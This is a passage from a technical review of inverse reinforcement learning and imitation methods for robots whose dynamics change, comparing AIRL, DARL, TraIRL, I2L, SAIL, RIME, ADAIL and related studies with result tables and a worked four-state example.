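State-only AIRL did barely better than chance on three robots. On HalfCheetah it did worse than chance, with about 70 percent of updates moving the two scores in different directions. It also did not consistently outperform the state-action version, although AIRL's reward transferred in Fu and colleagues' experiments because it was restricted to states.

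The consistency measure has a weakness because Luo and colleagues scored each reward on the policies trained with it. If a policy never learns to walk, its true score hardly changes between updates, and whether the true and learned scores agree depends on noise. Low consistency can therefore be a result of failed training as well as a cause. The high scores also need careful interpretation because DARL uses GAIL's never-negative reward. In Hopper, Walker and Ant, episodes end when the robot falls, so both that reward and the true one favor staying upright. HalfCheetah's episodes have a fixed length, so DARL's 0.92 there is more convincing.

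Policies trained on DARL's reward scored about as well as the oracle and learned faster, which suggests that the reward still contains some of the guidance that shaping provides. But the weight on DARL's compression penalty matters a great deal, and Luo and colleagues set it separately for each robot, from 0.0003 on Hopper and Walker to 1 on Ant. Too small a weight leaves information about the dynamics in the reward, while too large a weight removes information that the reward needs. Someone who doesn't know the true reward would have no score to use in choosing the weight.

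Luo and colleagues also moved GAIL's policy to the changed environments without retraining it. A frozen policy like this had failed in Fu and colleagues' tests, but under changed gravity it outperformed policies retrained on GAIL's reward or on the rewards from either version of AIRL, none of which worked. In a separate comparison, Luo and colleagues state that no policy trained on GAIL's reward for these robots performed as well as the frozen one.

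DARL did at least as well as the frozen policy when only gravity changed. When Luo and colleagues also changed the damping in the robots' joints, DARL scored much lower than the frozen policy on Ant. They suggest that Ant's many state and action variables make it hard to remove information about the dynamics, and that whatever remains does more harm when the dynamics change more.

The two sets of results are compatible because the changes are so different. Moving the maze's passage makes the old route useless. Stronger gravity makes running harder, but the robot should still run in roughly the same way, so a policy that tolerates small disturbances may already be adequate. A retrained policy has to learn to run from scratch, and reward errors that wouldn't matter to a competent runner can stop it early in training. Frozen-policy transfer is therefore a stronger baseline when the best behavior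 barely changes than when it reverses.

Luo and colleagues also gave g and h networks of the same size, with three hidden layers each, whereas the original AIRL had a linear g. The larger network could have let g capture more of the source environment, though they didn't test this.

### Fitting the reward to the policy it trains

Szot and colleagues argue in *BC-IRL* (2023) that maximum-entropy methods overfit because they learn to give high rewards around the demonstrations, which leaves the policy with little guidance in other states. Their method instead trains a policy on the current reward, compares it with the expert's demonstrations, and adjusts the reward so that the next policy will match them better.

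Szot and colleagues report more than twice the success rate of earlier inverse reinforcement learning methods in demanding tests of generalization. This supports their point about overfitting but doesn't remove the ambiguity from shaping. The three tied rewards in the four-state example all train the expert's policy, so each passes the comparison. Fitting a reward through the policy it trains can help with states the demonstrations missed, but it can't show which reward will still work under new dynamics.

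### Learning from varied experts

Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, look for that evidence in differences between experts. Suppose several people cross a grid to the same corner by different paths, but most of the recordings show the same path. A learner that pools the recordings may reward taking that path rather than reaching the corner. If an obstacle later blocks the path, the reward will mislead a new policy trained on it.

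Their remedy keeps the recordings in groups, one for each expert or set of conditions. For each group, the algorithm tests whether scaling the learned reward slightly up or down would improve the fit to that group alone, and adds a penalty if it would. A reward that credits one group's habits fits the groups unequally and is penalized, so training favors a reward that explains them all. The idea comes from invariant risk minimization, a technique for classifiers whose data come from several sources.

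On a small grid with three groups of experts, the ordinary maximum-entropy method partly failed to recover a meaningful reward. Adding the penalty produced a reward that accounted for all three paths.

Ovinnikov and colleagues then tried the penalty on five simulated robots, with AIRL, GAIL and a simpler maximum-entropy method. They took ten demonstrations per robot from trained SAC policies, and varied them by adding random noise to the action at about 30 percent of the steps. After recovering a reward, they changed the robot's body mass, joint range, motor range or friction with the ground, and used SAC to train a new policy from scratch on that reward. The table gives AIRL's scores with changed body mass, averaged over five training runs. The "smoothness" column shows scores with an added standard penalty that stops the discriminator's output from changing too sharply.

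| Robot | Plain AIRL | AIRL + smoothness | AIRL + invariance | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 | 3,168 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 | 3,565 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 | 3,120 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 | 4,341 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 | 4,774 |

With the invariance penalty, the new policies matched or beat the expert on every robot except Ant. The demonstrations probably contained the added noise, which makes beating the expert less surprising.

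Much of the improvement doesn't depend on invariance, however. On Walker, plain AIRL scored about zero, while the smoothness penalty alone brought it to 95 percent of the expert's score. It did the same for Hopper. The smoothness penalty only keeps the discriminator smooth and doesn't distinguish between experts or between the goal and the dynamics, so plain AIRL's failure on these robots looks more like unstable training than a reward entangled with the dynamics. On Humanoid, plain AIRL did well and smoothing more than halved its score. The invariance penalty clearly improved scores beyond smoothing on Ant, Walker and Humanoid, but scores varied widely between runs. On Ant, the scores with the penalty had a mean of 1,880 and a standard deviation of 935.

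The results also count against the strongest version of Zhang and colleagues' claim. They argue that SAC can't fully separate the reward from the source dynamics, but Ovinnikov and colleagues learned every reward with SAC, and several still trained good policies after the dynamics changed. The disturbances were modest, though, and a reward that depends slightly on the source dynamics may be good enough for a robot that is only a little heavier.

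Rewards extracted from GAIL did worse. Even with the invariance penalty, policies trained on them reached between 7 percent of the expert's score (on Ant) and 85 percent (on Hopper, where staying upright alone earns a respectable score). AIRL's structured discriminator therefore has an advantage over GAIL's when researchers reuse the reward, though neither is dependable without further help.

Ovinnikov and colleagues chose the best-performing penalty weight separately for each robot, and they describe the need for this tuning as the method's main limitation. They didn't include a cloned policy or any other frozen policy in these comparisons. Given Luo and colleagues' result with gravity, that is a serious gap, because the expert's own policy might also have coped with a small change in mass.

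### Learning from several environments

The theory in the previous section favors demonstrations from environments that differ. In *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, Gui and Doshi (2025) used two source environments to learn a reward for a third. In one experiment, they disabled HalfCheetah's rear leg in one source and its front leg in the other, then tested the reward on a robot with both legs working. In another, they disabled a different pair of the Ant robot's legs in each of three environments.

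TraIRL is based on the idea that a disabled leg changes how an ant's legs move much more than how its torso moves, so a reward that depends on the torso should carry over to an ant with another injury. The method trains one network to compress states from both sources into the same short description, and a separate network for each source to reconstruct the original states from it. A discriminator compares the expert with the learner using only the compressed description, and its output shapes a state-only reward. Since one description has to serve both robots, the hope is that it keeps what they share.

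Gui and Doshi recorded 50 demonstrations and trained policies from scratch in the target environment. They compared TraIRL with AIRL, f-IRL and I2L, an imitation method for learners whose dynamics differ from the expert's. The expert in the table is the best policy for the target environment, so it serves as the oracle.

| Target | AIRL | f-IRL | I2L | TraIRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, no disability | 2,684 | 3,582 | 4,513 | 4,746 | 7,590 |
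| Ant, a new pair of legs disabled | 947 | 1,598 | 2,585 | 2,918 | 3,369 |

TraIRL reached 63 percent of the expert's score on HalfCheetah and 87 percent on the ant. Unusually, the target robot in the HalfCheetah test is more capable than either robot in the demonstrations. Gui and Doshi explain that their reward concentrates on the torso and doesn't encourage the legs to work together, so the new policy didn't learn to make full use of two good legs. The focus on the torso let the reward transfer but also limited how well it could guide the robot.

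AIRL reached only 35 percent and 28 percent of the expert's scores, but these results are weak evidence about transfer. AIRL also fell well short of the expert in the HalfCheetah source environments, scoring 2,574 against 5,052 and 1,577 against 5,499. A reward that can't reproduce the expert's behavior in its source environment has nothing useful to transfer. Gui and Doshi also used SAC for all the reinforcement learning, a setting that Zhang and colleagues consider unfair to AIRL.

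The comparison also favors TraIRL because it learned from two environments, while Gui and Doshi describe AIRL and f-IRL as relying on one. Rolland and colleagues' results show that an extra environment can rule out wrong rewards without any compression, so the table can't separate the effect of the compressed description from that of the second set of demonstrations. As evidence for the compression, Gui and Doshi show that it brings the robots' state distributions closer together. On HalfCheetah, for example, the distance between the source with the disabled rear leg and the target falls from 2.83 to 1.46. But these distances are measured in two spaces with different scales, and a compression that simply shrinks everything would lower them too.

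Their theorem is also weaker than it seems. It guarantees transfer if the best policy in the target and the policy trained on the learned reward both visit compressed states about as often as the source experts do. The condition on the trained policy nearly assumes the conclusion, because it requires retraining in the target to reproduce the experts' pattern of visits.

In a further test, TraIRL learned a reward from two simulated environments in which a robot arm feeds a person, who stays still in one and has tremors in the other. The reward was then used to train the arm to scratch an itch. TraIRL scored −3.8, compared with −10.1 for I2L, −22.4 for AIRL and −1.2 for the expert. This experiment tests more than changed dynamics, because the task changed along with the environment. The reward transferred because both tasks require moving the end of the arm precisely to a spot on a person's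 body.

In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Buening and colleagues point out that a reward learned from a single environment can fail after a slight change in dynamics, even with abundant data. Their algorithm therefore selects informative environments one after another for the expert to demonstrate in, and a second algorithm infers one reward from all the demonstrations. They report that this approach is more robust than several inverse reinforcement learning and imitation methods, including RIME, which imitates from several perturbed environments.

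The choice of environment affects how much the learner learns. In the four-state example, closing L and opening R teaches it far more than swapping the exits. But someone has to build or simulate each environment and persuade an expert to perform in it, which may be easy in a grid and is harder when the expert is a surgeon or a driver.

Yu and colleagues introduced PEMIRL in *Meta-inverse reinforcement learning with probabilistic context variables* (2019). It first trains on demonstrations of many related tasks, then needs only a single demonstration to adapt its reward to a new task. In a version of the maze test, the demonstration showed a new goal, and the wall then moved. The imitation baseline followed the old route and got stuck at the wall, while an agent retrained on the adapted reward found the way around. This repeats Fu and colleagues' result with a goal inferred from one demonstration,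 on the kind of change where copying is least likely to work.

### The studies side by side

The table includes only studies that changed the dynamics and compared the results with an oracle or an expert. The last column doesn't rank the studies, because they used different robots and reference scores. For instance, Ovinnikov and colleagues compare their results with those of the expert who gave the demonstrations.

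| Study | What changed | What moved to the target | Cloning baseline? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Maze wall moved; ant's front legs disabled | Rewards; GAIL policy, frozen | No | State-only AIRL near the oracle in the maze, 41% of it on the ant |
| Zhang and colleagues | Maze layout (three pairs); ant's legs disabled or lengthened | Rewards; cloned policy, frozen | Yes | Close to the oracle when PPO learned the reward and SAC retrained; poor when SAC learned the reward |
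| Luo and colleagues | Gravity, varied by episode | Rewards; GAIL policy, frozen | No | DARL level with the oracle; AIRL and GAIL rewards failed |
| Luo and colleagues, harder test | Gravity and joint damping | Rewards; GAIL policy, frozen | No | DARL far below the frozen policy on Ant |
| Ovinnikov and colleagues | Body mass, joint range, motor range or friction | Rewards | No | With disturbed mass, AIRL plus invariance at 59% of the expert on Ant and above the expert on four other robots |
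| Gui and Doshi | Which legs work | Rewards, learned from two sources | No | TraIRL at 63% of the target's expert on HalfCheetah and 87% on Ant |

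## Can an imitator handle changed dynamics without a reusable reward?

Gui and Doshi's comparison included I2L, which transfers no reward to the target environment. It learns its policy there by matching the states in the expert's recordings and ignoring the expert's actions. On the injured ant, it did nearly as well as a policy trained on TraIRL's reward and far better than one trained on AIRL's. So an imitator can adapt to changed dynamics without a reward that works in both environments. Other methods train one policy under many different dynamics, in the hope that a new environment will resemble one of them.

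### Matching states instead of actions

In the four-state environment, the expert visits S, then L, then G. After the exits of S swap, a learner that goes right visits the same states. An algorithm that compares only states will therefore train the learner to go right and earn the full 8.1, even though the algorithm never infers that G holds the reward.

State matching also copes fairly well with the change that made the reward for L fail, in which L becomes a dead end and a path opens from R to G. No policy can now visit the same states as the expert, so the learner looks for the closest match. The expert's occupancy is 0.9 for L and 8.1 for G. Going left gives 9 for L and nothing for G, while going right gives 0.9 for R and 8.1 for G, which is much closer. If we measure the mismatch by summing the absolute differences, the closest match goes left one time in ten, because that reproduces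 the expert's 0.9 for L. The learner gets stuck in L those times, so its average return is about 7.3 instead of 8.1.

State matching copies the expert's route as well as its destination, so it can miss a better route when the dynamics change. Suppose that moving right from S now leads straight to G. The best policy takes this shortcut and earns 9, and an agent retrained on the true reward would find it. A state-matching learner still goes left and earns 8.1, because going left reproduces the expert's visits exactly.

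Some algorithms train the learner to match the expert's pairs of successive states, which is harder after the dynamics change. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) points out that the target environment may have no action that leads from one recorded state to the next, like the step from L to G once L closes. The paper trains a second policy, the "advisor", in the target environment to reach states close to the expert's. The learner then imitates the advisor instead of the expert.

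### I2L: imitating the learner's own best attempts

I2L, short for indirect imitation learning, also puts a substitute between the expert and the learner. Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, use a small collection of the learner's own best attempts in the target. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the target and record its trajectories.
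2. Train a critic, a network that gives high scores to states the expert visited and low scores to states in the collection. Score each new trajectory by its average, and keep the five best so far.
3. Run AIRL with the collection in place of the expert's demonstrations.

AIRL can't learn from states alone because its discriminator uses the policy's probability of each action. The collection supplies the missing actions, and they have the right effects in the target because the learner took them there. The function f that this AIRL learns is an advantage, which is entangled with the target's dynamics just as Fu and colleagues' state-action reward was entangled with the source's. The entanglement is harmless here because the policy stays in the target.

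Gangwani and Peng gave the learner a single demonstration of 1,000 states, with no actions, from a simulated robot under normal conditions. In the learner's environment, they halved gravity, doubled the density of the robot's body or tripled the friction in its joints. They compared I2L with GAIfO, a version of GAIL whose discriminator takes pairs of successive states as input. The table gives average scores over eight runs.

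| Robot | GAIfO, no change | GAIfO, half gravity | I2L, no change | I2L, half gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,082 | 1,518 | 5,240 | 4,155 |
| Walker | 3,122 | 2,995 | 4,107 | 3,547 |
| Hopper | 2,121 | 1,683 | 2,751 | 2,566 |
| Ant | 3,452 | 594 | 3,320 | 1,617 |

When gravity was halved, I2L lost 7 percent of its score on Hopper and 51 percent on Ant, while GAIfO lost 21 percent on Hopper and 83 percent on Ant. The other changes gave similar gaps. When density was doubled on HalfCheetah, the score of a version of GAIL that compares single states fell from 5,974 to 923, while I2L's fell from 5,240 to 3,975.

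They also ran the original GAIL and AIRL in the target environment, with the expert's actions included in the demonstration. Both generally did worse than I2L despite the extra information. Gangwani and Peng's explanation is that an action recorded under the old dynamics leads to a different state under the new ones, so it is a poor example to follow.

When Gangwani and Peng ran the expert's own ant policy at half gravity without retraining it, it did badly. This also limits what we can conclude from Luo and colleagues' tests, in which a frozen policy coped well with changed gravity. Half gravity is slightly below the weakest gravity Luo and colleagues tried, and the two teams started from different policies.

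Cloning can also use the expert's states, as BCO does. It explores the target to learn an inverse dynamics model, which estimates the action that leads from one state to another. It then uses the model to label the expert's recorded states with actions, and clones the labeled data. After the exits swap, the model would label the step from S to L as "right", and the clone would reach the goal. If L closes instead, the model would still give the action that leads from S to L, so the clone would walk into the dead end. BCO infers each action from a single step, whereas a learner that matches total visits takes account of where each step eventually leads.

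In Gangwani and Peng's tests, BCO failed on three of the four robots even with unchanged dynamics. It learned a good policy for the fourth, Ant, only with unchanged dynamics or double density. Gangwani and Peng suggest this is because an accurate inverse model is hard to learn and the clone's errors accumulate. The failures therefore don't show whether labeling states with new actions helps under changed dynamics.

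### State alignment: predicting the next state

Liu, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning*, combined an inverse model with a reward for matching the expert's states. Their method, SAIL, trains a network on the demonstrations to predict the desired next state. The inverse model, trained on random actions in the target environment, then picks an action to reach that state. If the robot has drifted slightly, the network still predicts a state near the expert's path, so the action leads back toward it, a correction missing from a clone that predicts actions directly.

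Predictions become unreliable when the robot strays far from the recordings, so SAIL also trains a critic like I2L's and rewards the policy for states that resemble the expert's. That reward alone would not be enough, because a robot that runs slowly through ten cycles of its gait visits roughly the same states as one that runs quickly through a hundred in the same time. SAIL therefore also penalizes the policy for straying from the actions that the inverse model suggests.

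Liu and colleagues recorded demonstrations from a standard swimming robot and a standard ant, then altered the learner's body. GAIL, AIRL and SAIL trained with the altered body, while behavior cloning used only the recordings.

| Change to the learner's body | BC | GAIL | AIRL | SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, body segments resized | 249 | 228 | 283 | 288 |
| Swimmer, 1/20 the density | 278 | −4 | 68 | 343 |
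| Swimmer, 2.5 times the density | 256 | 255 | 301 | 286 |
| Ant, front legs a quarter shorter | 1,042 | −1,034 | −3,253 | 3,306 |
| Ant, double density and motor gearing | 551 | −1,089 | −62 | 5,608 |
| Ant, 1/10 the density | 4,937 | −972 | −626 | 4,335 |

SAIL's advantage is clear on the heavy ant and on the ant with short front legs, where copying the old actions puts the robot in dangerous positions. The clone beat SAIL on the light ant, and AIRL beat SAIL on the heavy swimmer. On most of these bodies, the clone moved less efficiently than the expert but didn't fail.

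GAIL's and AIRL's scores on the ants with altered bodies are weak evidence about how they handle changed dynamics, because both already trailed cloning on the standard ant. There, with 50 demonstrations, AIRL scored −394 and GAIL 284, while a clone scored 5,853 and the expert 6,191. Liu and colleagues had limited every learner to fewer than a million steps of practice, a small fraction of what Ho and Ermon gave GAIL on similar robots.

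SAIL also depends on tuning a setting that controls how far its next-state predictor smooths over small differences between states. On the heavy ant, two middle values gave final scores of about 5,000, while the highest and lowest values tried gave less than 400. Replacing the predictor with an ordinary network gave a score of −62. Liu and colleagues could compare these results because they had the true reward in the target environment, which someone relying on imitation would not have.

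In an appendix, Liu and colleagues argue that state-only AIRL can't learn some periodic behavior. In their example, an agent can stay in its current state or switch to the only other one, and the expert always switches. AIRL's f is a function of the current state plus a function of the next one. For switching to be better in the first state, the next-state function must be higher for the second state. For switching to be better in the second state, it must be higher for the first, and both can't be true. The example is correct, but it breaks AIRL's assumption that the true reward depends only on the state, because this expert is rewarded for switching. Liu and colleagues suggest that running robots are an extension of the same problem. That seems too strong, since swimming is also periodic and AIRL matched the expert on the unaltered swimmer. A robot's state includes its joint velocities,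 so its state differs between the two halves of a stroke.

In their most extreme test, Liu and colleagues trained an ant robot to cross a U-shaped maze using recordings of a simple point robot. After a million training steps, the ant reached the other side 80 percent of the time. The two robots share only their position in the maze, and the researchers told the algorithm to match only that. This instruction partly served as a reward, because it specified that position mattered and the movement of the legs didn't.

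State matching thus has the same main requirement as reward transfer, which is that the learner must practice in the target environment. The learner also needs the expert's recordings while it practices, and the expert's states must be reachable and still worth reaching. If the dynamics change again, the learner has to start over with the recordings, whereas a transferable reward would already be available.

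### One policy for many dynamics

If the learner can't practice in the target environment, it can prepare in advance for a range of targets. RIME, the method in *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (Chae, Han and colleagues, 2022), samples a few environments that differ in, for example, gravity or mass. An expert trained for each environment gives demonstrations, and the learner practices in all of them to produce one policy that has to work across the whole range.

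They first tried a simpler design, with demonstrations from three gravity levels but practice only at the normal level. The policy imitated whichever expert it currently resembled least. This was more robust than ordinary GAIL, but they judged the performance unsatisfactory and concluded that both the demonstrations and the practice conditions have to vary.

RIME compares the policy's action probabilities with each expert's in the states the policy visits, and minimizes a weighted sum of the differences. The weights can vary by state, so the policy can follow different experts in different places. The researchers avoid matching occupancy measures because, they argue, occupancies pooled from several environments don't determine a policy. This is doubtful, because if the learner uses one policy everywhere, the fraction of visits to a state in which it takes each action still gives that policy.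 The more basic problem with matching occupancies is that the experts act differently, so there may be no single policy that produces their pooled visits.

Chae and colleagues report that RIME is significantly more robust than standard imitation methods when the dynamics change. RIME should work best when the experts mostly agree, or when the state reveals the dynamics. In the four-state example, the source expert goes left from S and the swapped-environment expert goes right. A policy that can't tell which environment it is in and weights the two experts equally will choose at random, earning an average of 4.05 in each environment.

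*ADAIL* (Lu and Tompson, 2020) trains a policy that responds to the dynamics. The demonstrations all come from one source environment, but the learner practices in a simulator whose physics changes between runs. During training, the policy receives the true physical parameters, such as friction, as an extra input. At test time, it instead receives estimates from a separate network, which learns to infer the parameters from a state, an action and the next state. The discriminator could identify the learner by the effects of unfamiliar physics instead of by its behavior, so Lu and Tompson train one of the discriminator's layers to keep another network from recovering the physical parameters from that layer's output.

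Lu and Tompson's clearest test uses Cartpole, where a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. The expert demonstrated with a force of 1, and the learner practiced with forces between −1 and 1. A negative force pushes the cart the opposite way, so copying the expert's actions makes the pole fall. GAIL, trained on the same range of forces, failed for all negative forces because its policy received no information about the sign. ADAIL did as well with negative forces as with positive ones. When Lu and Tompson gave ADAIL's policy random values in place of the estimates, it failed at every force.

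In ADAIL's Cartpole experiment, giving the policy information about the dynamics helped, but the demonstrations may have contributed little. ADAIL uses GAIL's never-negative reward, and a Cartpole episode ends when the pole falls. A policy that knew the sign of the force might therefore have learned to balance the pole from any positive reward, as Kostrikov and colleagues' Hopper learned to stay upright.

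HalfCheetah is a better test because its episodes don't end early. Lu and Tompson varied its friction and the horizontal component of gravity. ADAIL matched the expert in the source environment and still performed well in the others, while GAIL with varied practice adapted to some extent but fell short of the expert even in the source. They then excluded a block of conditions around the source from the learner's practice. Given the true parameters, the policy still did fairly well in those conditions. It did worse with estimated parameters, because the network that estimated them was inaccurate on physics it had never seen. The method also needs a simulator with adjustable physics. A version that learns its own description of the dynamics doesn't need the true parameters, but Lu and Tompson tested it only on friction in HalfCheetah, as a proof of concept.

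### Robust versions of cloning

Cloning has its own robust versions, which require neither practice nor several environments. Distributionally robust behavior cloning, which researchers introduced in 2023, assumes that the true dynamics lie within some distance of the source's and prepares the clone for the worst case in that range. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) uses an objective of this kind to choose a policy from a pretrained family:

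minimize over π: max over T of E[difference between π(· | s) and π_E(· | s)],

where the expectation is over the states that the expert's policy would visit under dynamics T. For each state and action, T may shift at most a fixed amount of probability to other next states.

This objective trains the clone to be accurate in states that the expert didn't visit in the source but would visit if the dynamics changed. It therefore protects against drift that the new dynamics cause. But the clone still copies the expert's source policy, so even a perfect robust clone goes left in S after the exits swap. These methods suit small changes after which the expert's policy would still be adequate.

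*Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (2025) criticizes the 2023 method for preparing the clone for patterns of visits that the expert couldn't produce under any allowed dynamics. Its own method considers only possible patterns. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) adds safety requirements to robustness. All of these methods still imitate the expert's policy.

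### One training environment or ten

Villin and colleagues compare cloning, reward inference and varied training on equal terms, which the experiments above don't do. The environments were small and randomly generated, with 20 states and 5 actions. They built ten training environments that share one reward, gave the learner 100 demonstrations of 100 steps each, and tested it in 1,000 new environments. They repeated the whole procedure with 20 random seeds.

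Cloning, GAIL and a basic form of inverse reinforcement learning received all 100 demonstrations from one randomly chosen training environment. RIME learned from several environments. The remaining methods, including the environment-design algorithm of Buening and colleagues, inferred one reward from demonstrations across the set. They either cycled through the environments or chose the next one based on what they still needed to learn.

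At test time, cloning and RIME used the same policy in every environment. Every other method, including GAIL, computed a new policy for each test environment from its learned reward. The table shows each method's loss in the worst of the 1,000 environments, multiplied by 100. The loss is the shortfall from the best achievable return, including the entropy bonus.

| Method | Demonstrations from | Policy in a new environment | Uniformly diverse set | Arbitrarily diverse set |
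|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | One environment | Unchanged | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL | One environment | Recomputed | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL | One environment | Recomputed | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| RIME | Several | Unchanged | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| IRL, in turn | All ten | Recomputed | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Environment design | Chosen from the ten | Recomputed | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Active IRL, after a warm-up | Chosen from the ten | Recomputed | 2.93 | 13.63 |
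| Active IRL, from the start | Chosen from the ten | Recomputed | 2.86 | 12.63 |

With demonstrations from a single environment, inferring a reward led to a worst-case loss about 20 percent higher than cloning on both kinds of set. This happened even though the reward-inferring method computed a new policy for each test environment with full knowledge of the dynamics, while the clone did not adapt. GAIL's reward did even worse, as we would expect from its flat or misleading discriminator.

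Variety made a much larger difference on the uniformly diverse sets. Taking demonstrations from all ten environments in turn cut reward inference's loss from 18.18 to 3.15. RIME, which does not recover a reward, closed 83 percent of the gap between the clone and the best method. Variety alone was not enough on the arbitrarily diverse sets, where some environments are much more alike than others. RIME did worse than the clone there, and cycling through all ten environments lowered the loss by only 2 percent relative to cloning. Choosing the environments actively lowered it by 37 percent.

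The result for a single environment seems to conflict with Fu and colleagues' 16-state experiment, in which a reward equivalent to the cloned policy was almost useless under new dynamics. The difference probably comes from how the two studies assigned rewards. Fu and colleagues rewarded the agent only for being in one state, so an action's value depended only on where it led, and the preferences an expert learned under the old dynamics were useless under the new ones. Villin and colleagues gave every combination of state and action its own random reward. An action with a high immediate reward in the source environment has the same reward in any other environment, so copying the expert keeps part of its advantage.

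This also means that state-only AIRL's key assumption would have been false in these environments. The single-environment learner had to choose one of many possible rewards, then computed policies that pursued whatever that reward overvalued. A comparison using a state-only reward could favor reward inference.

### The part of the loss that data can't remove

Villin and colleagues prove a bound that explains why variety matters. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss in a new environment P is at most

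d⋆ d_U/(n m) + g⊥(P) B².

Here n is the number of rounds in which the learner chooses an environment, m is the number of demonstrations per round, and d_U is the number of independent directions of the reward that the training environments together reveal. d⋆ is a similar dimension that accounts for noise in the expert's trajectories, and B limits the size of the reward. g⊥(P) measures how much the best policy in P depends on reward directions that no training environment reveals.

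Doubling the number of demonstrations halves the first term but doesn't shrink the second, because more demonstrations from the same environments provide no information about the missing directions. In the four-state example, a learner that has seen only the source has this kind of bias when L closes. The bias disappears if the training environments reveal every direction that matters in P.

The first term doesn't depend on the size of the training set. If the learner cycles through the environments, the number of environments replaces d_U in the guarantee, since many of the demonstrations may repeat what the learner already knows. The active method estimates how strongly the best policy in each environment would respond to the uncertain parts of the reward, and requests a demonstration in the environment where the response is largest. On the arbitrarily diverse sets, it mostly chose environments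 that were either similar to many others or very different from all of them.

The proof requires a warm-up that visits every environment in turn, so that the first estimates are good enough to guide the choice. In practice, the warm-up made results worse. On the arbitrarily diverse sets, using a third of the demonstrations for it raised the loss in the training environments by about 15 percent. The bound also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert behaves as the maximum-entropy model predicts, with a known degree of randomness.

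The principal angles between environments poorly predicted the results in the table. In theory, a larger second angle makes it easier to recover a reward that works everywhere, yet after 100 demonstrations every method had a higher loss when it trained on the sets with larger angles. Those were the arbitrarily diverse sets, where the second angle averaged about 33 degrees. In the uniformly diverse sets it averaged only about 2 degrees, although Villin and colleagues had aimed for 45.

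### What an unsolvable maze reveals

Villin and colleagues also tested their method on sets of 100 mazes, each a 7 × 7 grid in which the agent earns a reward for waiting at one of three goals. In about a third of the mazes, walls cut the agent off from every goal. The active method without a warm-up often chose these unsolvable mazes, and it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling through the mazes reached after 100.

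An expert that can't reach any goal gains nothing by choosing one move over another, so under the maximum-entropy model it moves at random. Its random movement shows that the cells it can reach all have the same reward. Demonstrations in a solvable maze can't show this, because an expert walking down a corridor might be heading for the goal or might find the corridor itself rewarding.

The same trick works in the four-state example. Suppose L and R are both dead ends, so the agent can't reach G. An expert with the true reward would go left half the time, while an expert with a reward for L or for the act of going left would always go left. Observing the expert in this one unsolvable environment therefore rules out both false rewards.

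The inference relies on the expert acting at random when its actions don't affect its reward. A person in a sealed maze might instead stand still, search for a way out or give up. If the person stood still, the algorithm would infer that waiting there is rewarding. Unsolvable environments may therefore be among the most misleading when the expert is human, even though they may be among the most informative when the expert is ideal.

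These experiments are also much simpler than the robot tasks. No environment has more than 49 states, the reward has a separate known feature for each state-action pair, and the program computes policies exactly instead of learning them by trial and error. Villin and colleagues leave larger problems to future work, and they note that inferring a reward from many environments requires an optimal policy for each one, which becomes computationally demanding.

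The table doesn't include a clone trained on pooled demonstrations from all ten environments, or one that also receives the dynamics as an input, as ADAIL's policy does. Adding those clones could separate the effect of varied demonstrations from that of the inferred reward. RIME is the nearest substitute, and its good result on the uniformly diverse sets suggests that some of the gain from variety doesn't require a reward.

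## Do the results hold outside small simulated control tasks?

Villin and colleagues compared the methods in tiny environments, and most of the robot experiments gave the learner a short list of joint positions and velocities. A learner that works from images or on a real road network also encounters states that look unlike anything in the demonstrations, and an inferred reward has to give those states sensible values before an agent can plan with it. Studies in these settings often treat any difference between training and testing as a new environment, although in many of these studies only the starting state changes and the dynamics stay the same.

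### Cloning and GAIL in changed scenes

*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tests several kinds of change separately. In its simulator, a robot with a gripper moves around a square workspace containing colored blocks and goal regions. The eight tasks include pushing a block into the opposite corner and sorting a jumble of blocks by color. The researchers demonstrated each task with a keyboard, always from the same starting arrangement, and each learner received ten recordings. The learner sees four small color images covering the last half second. Scores run from 0 for doing nothing to 1 for a perfect result.

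They then ran the trained policies, without further training, in variants of each task. Only one variant changes the dynamics, by varying the friction and the strength of the robot's motors, neither of which the robot can observe directly. The others change what is in the workspace at the start. For each change, the table gives the average score over the tasks it applies to.

| What changes | BC | GAIL |
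|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Friction and motor strength | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Small shifts in position | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Block shapes | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Colors | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| All positions, at random | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Number of blocks, with their colors, shapes and positions | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The change in dynamics lowered cloning's score by only about 0.04 and GAIL's by about 0.03. Toyer and colleagues describe the change as subtle, so the old behavior probably still works, as it did under Luo and colleagues' altered gravity. We can't tell from this result how either method would handle a change like the moved wall.

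Random positions hurt performance far more, even though the physics stayed the same. In one task, where the robot has to push a wrongly colored block out of its region, it drove along a similar forward arc wherever it started. When colors changed, policies often froze or drove the wrong way, even on tasks where color doesn't matter.

Toyer and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to shift, rotate and recolor the training images by small random amounts. This raised the clone's score from 0.37 to 0.56 when objects moved a little, but only from 0.12 to 0.14 when positions were fully random. The shifts and rotations accounted for almost all of the gain.

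The second remedy replaced the fixed view of the workspace with a camera view centered on the robot. With random positions, this raised GAIL's score from 0.03 to 0.22. The benefit was clearest on the task of driving into a goal region, where policies with the centered view tended to turn until the region was in the middle of the image and then drive forward. That works wherever the region is. With random positions, GAIL scored 0.71 on this task with the centered view and 0.08 with the fixed view. But the centered view also made GAIL more sensitive to the region's color on this task. When the color changed, GAIL scored 0.40 with the centered view and 0.95 with the fixed view.

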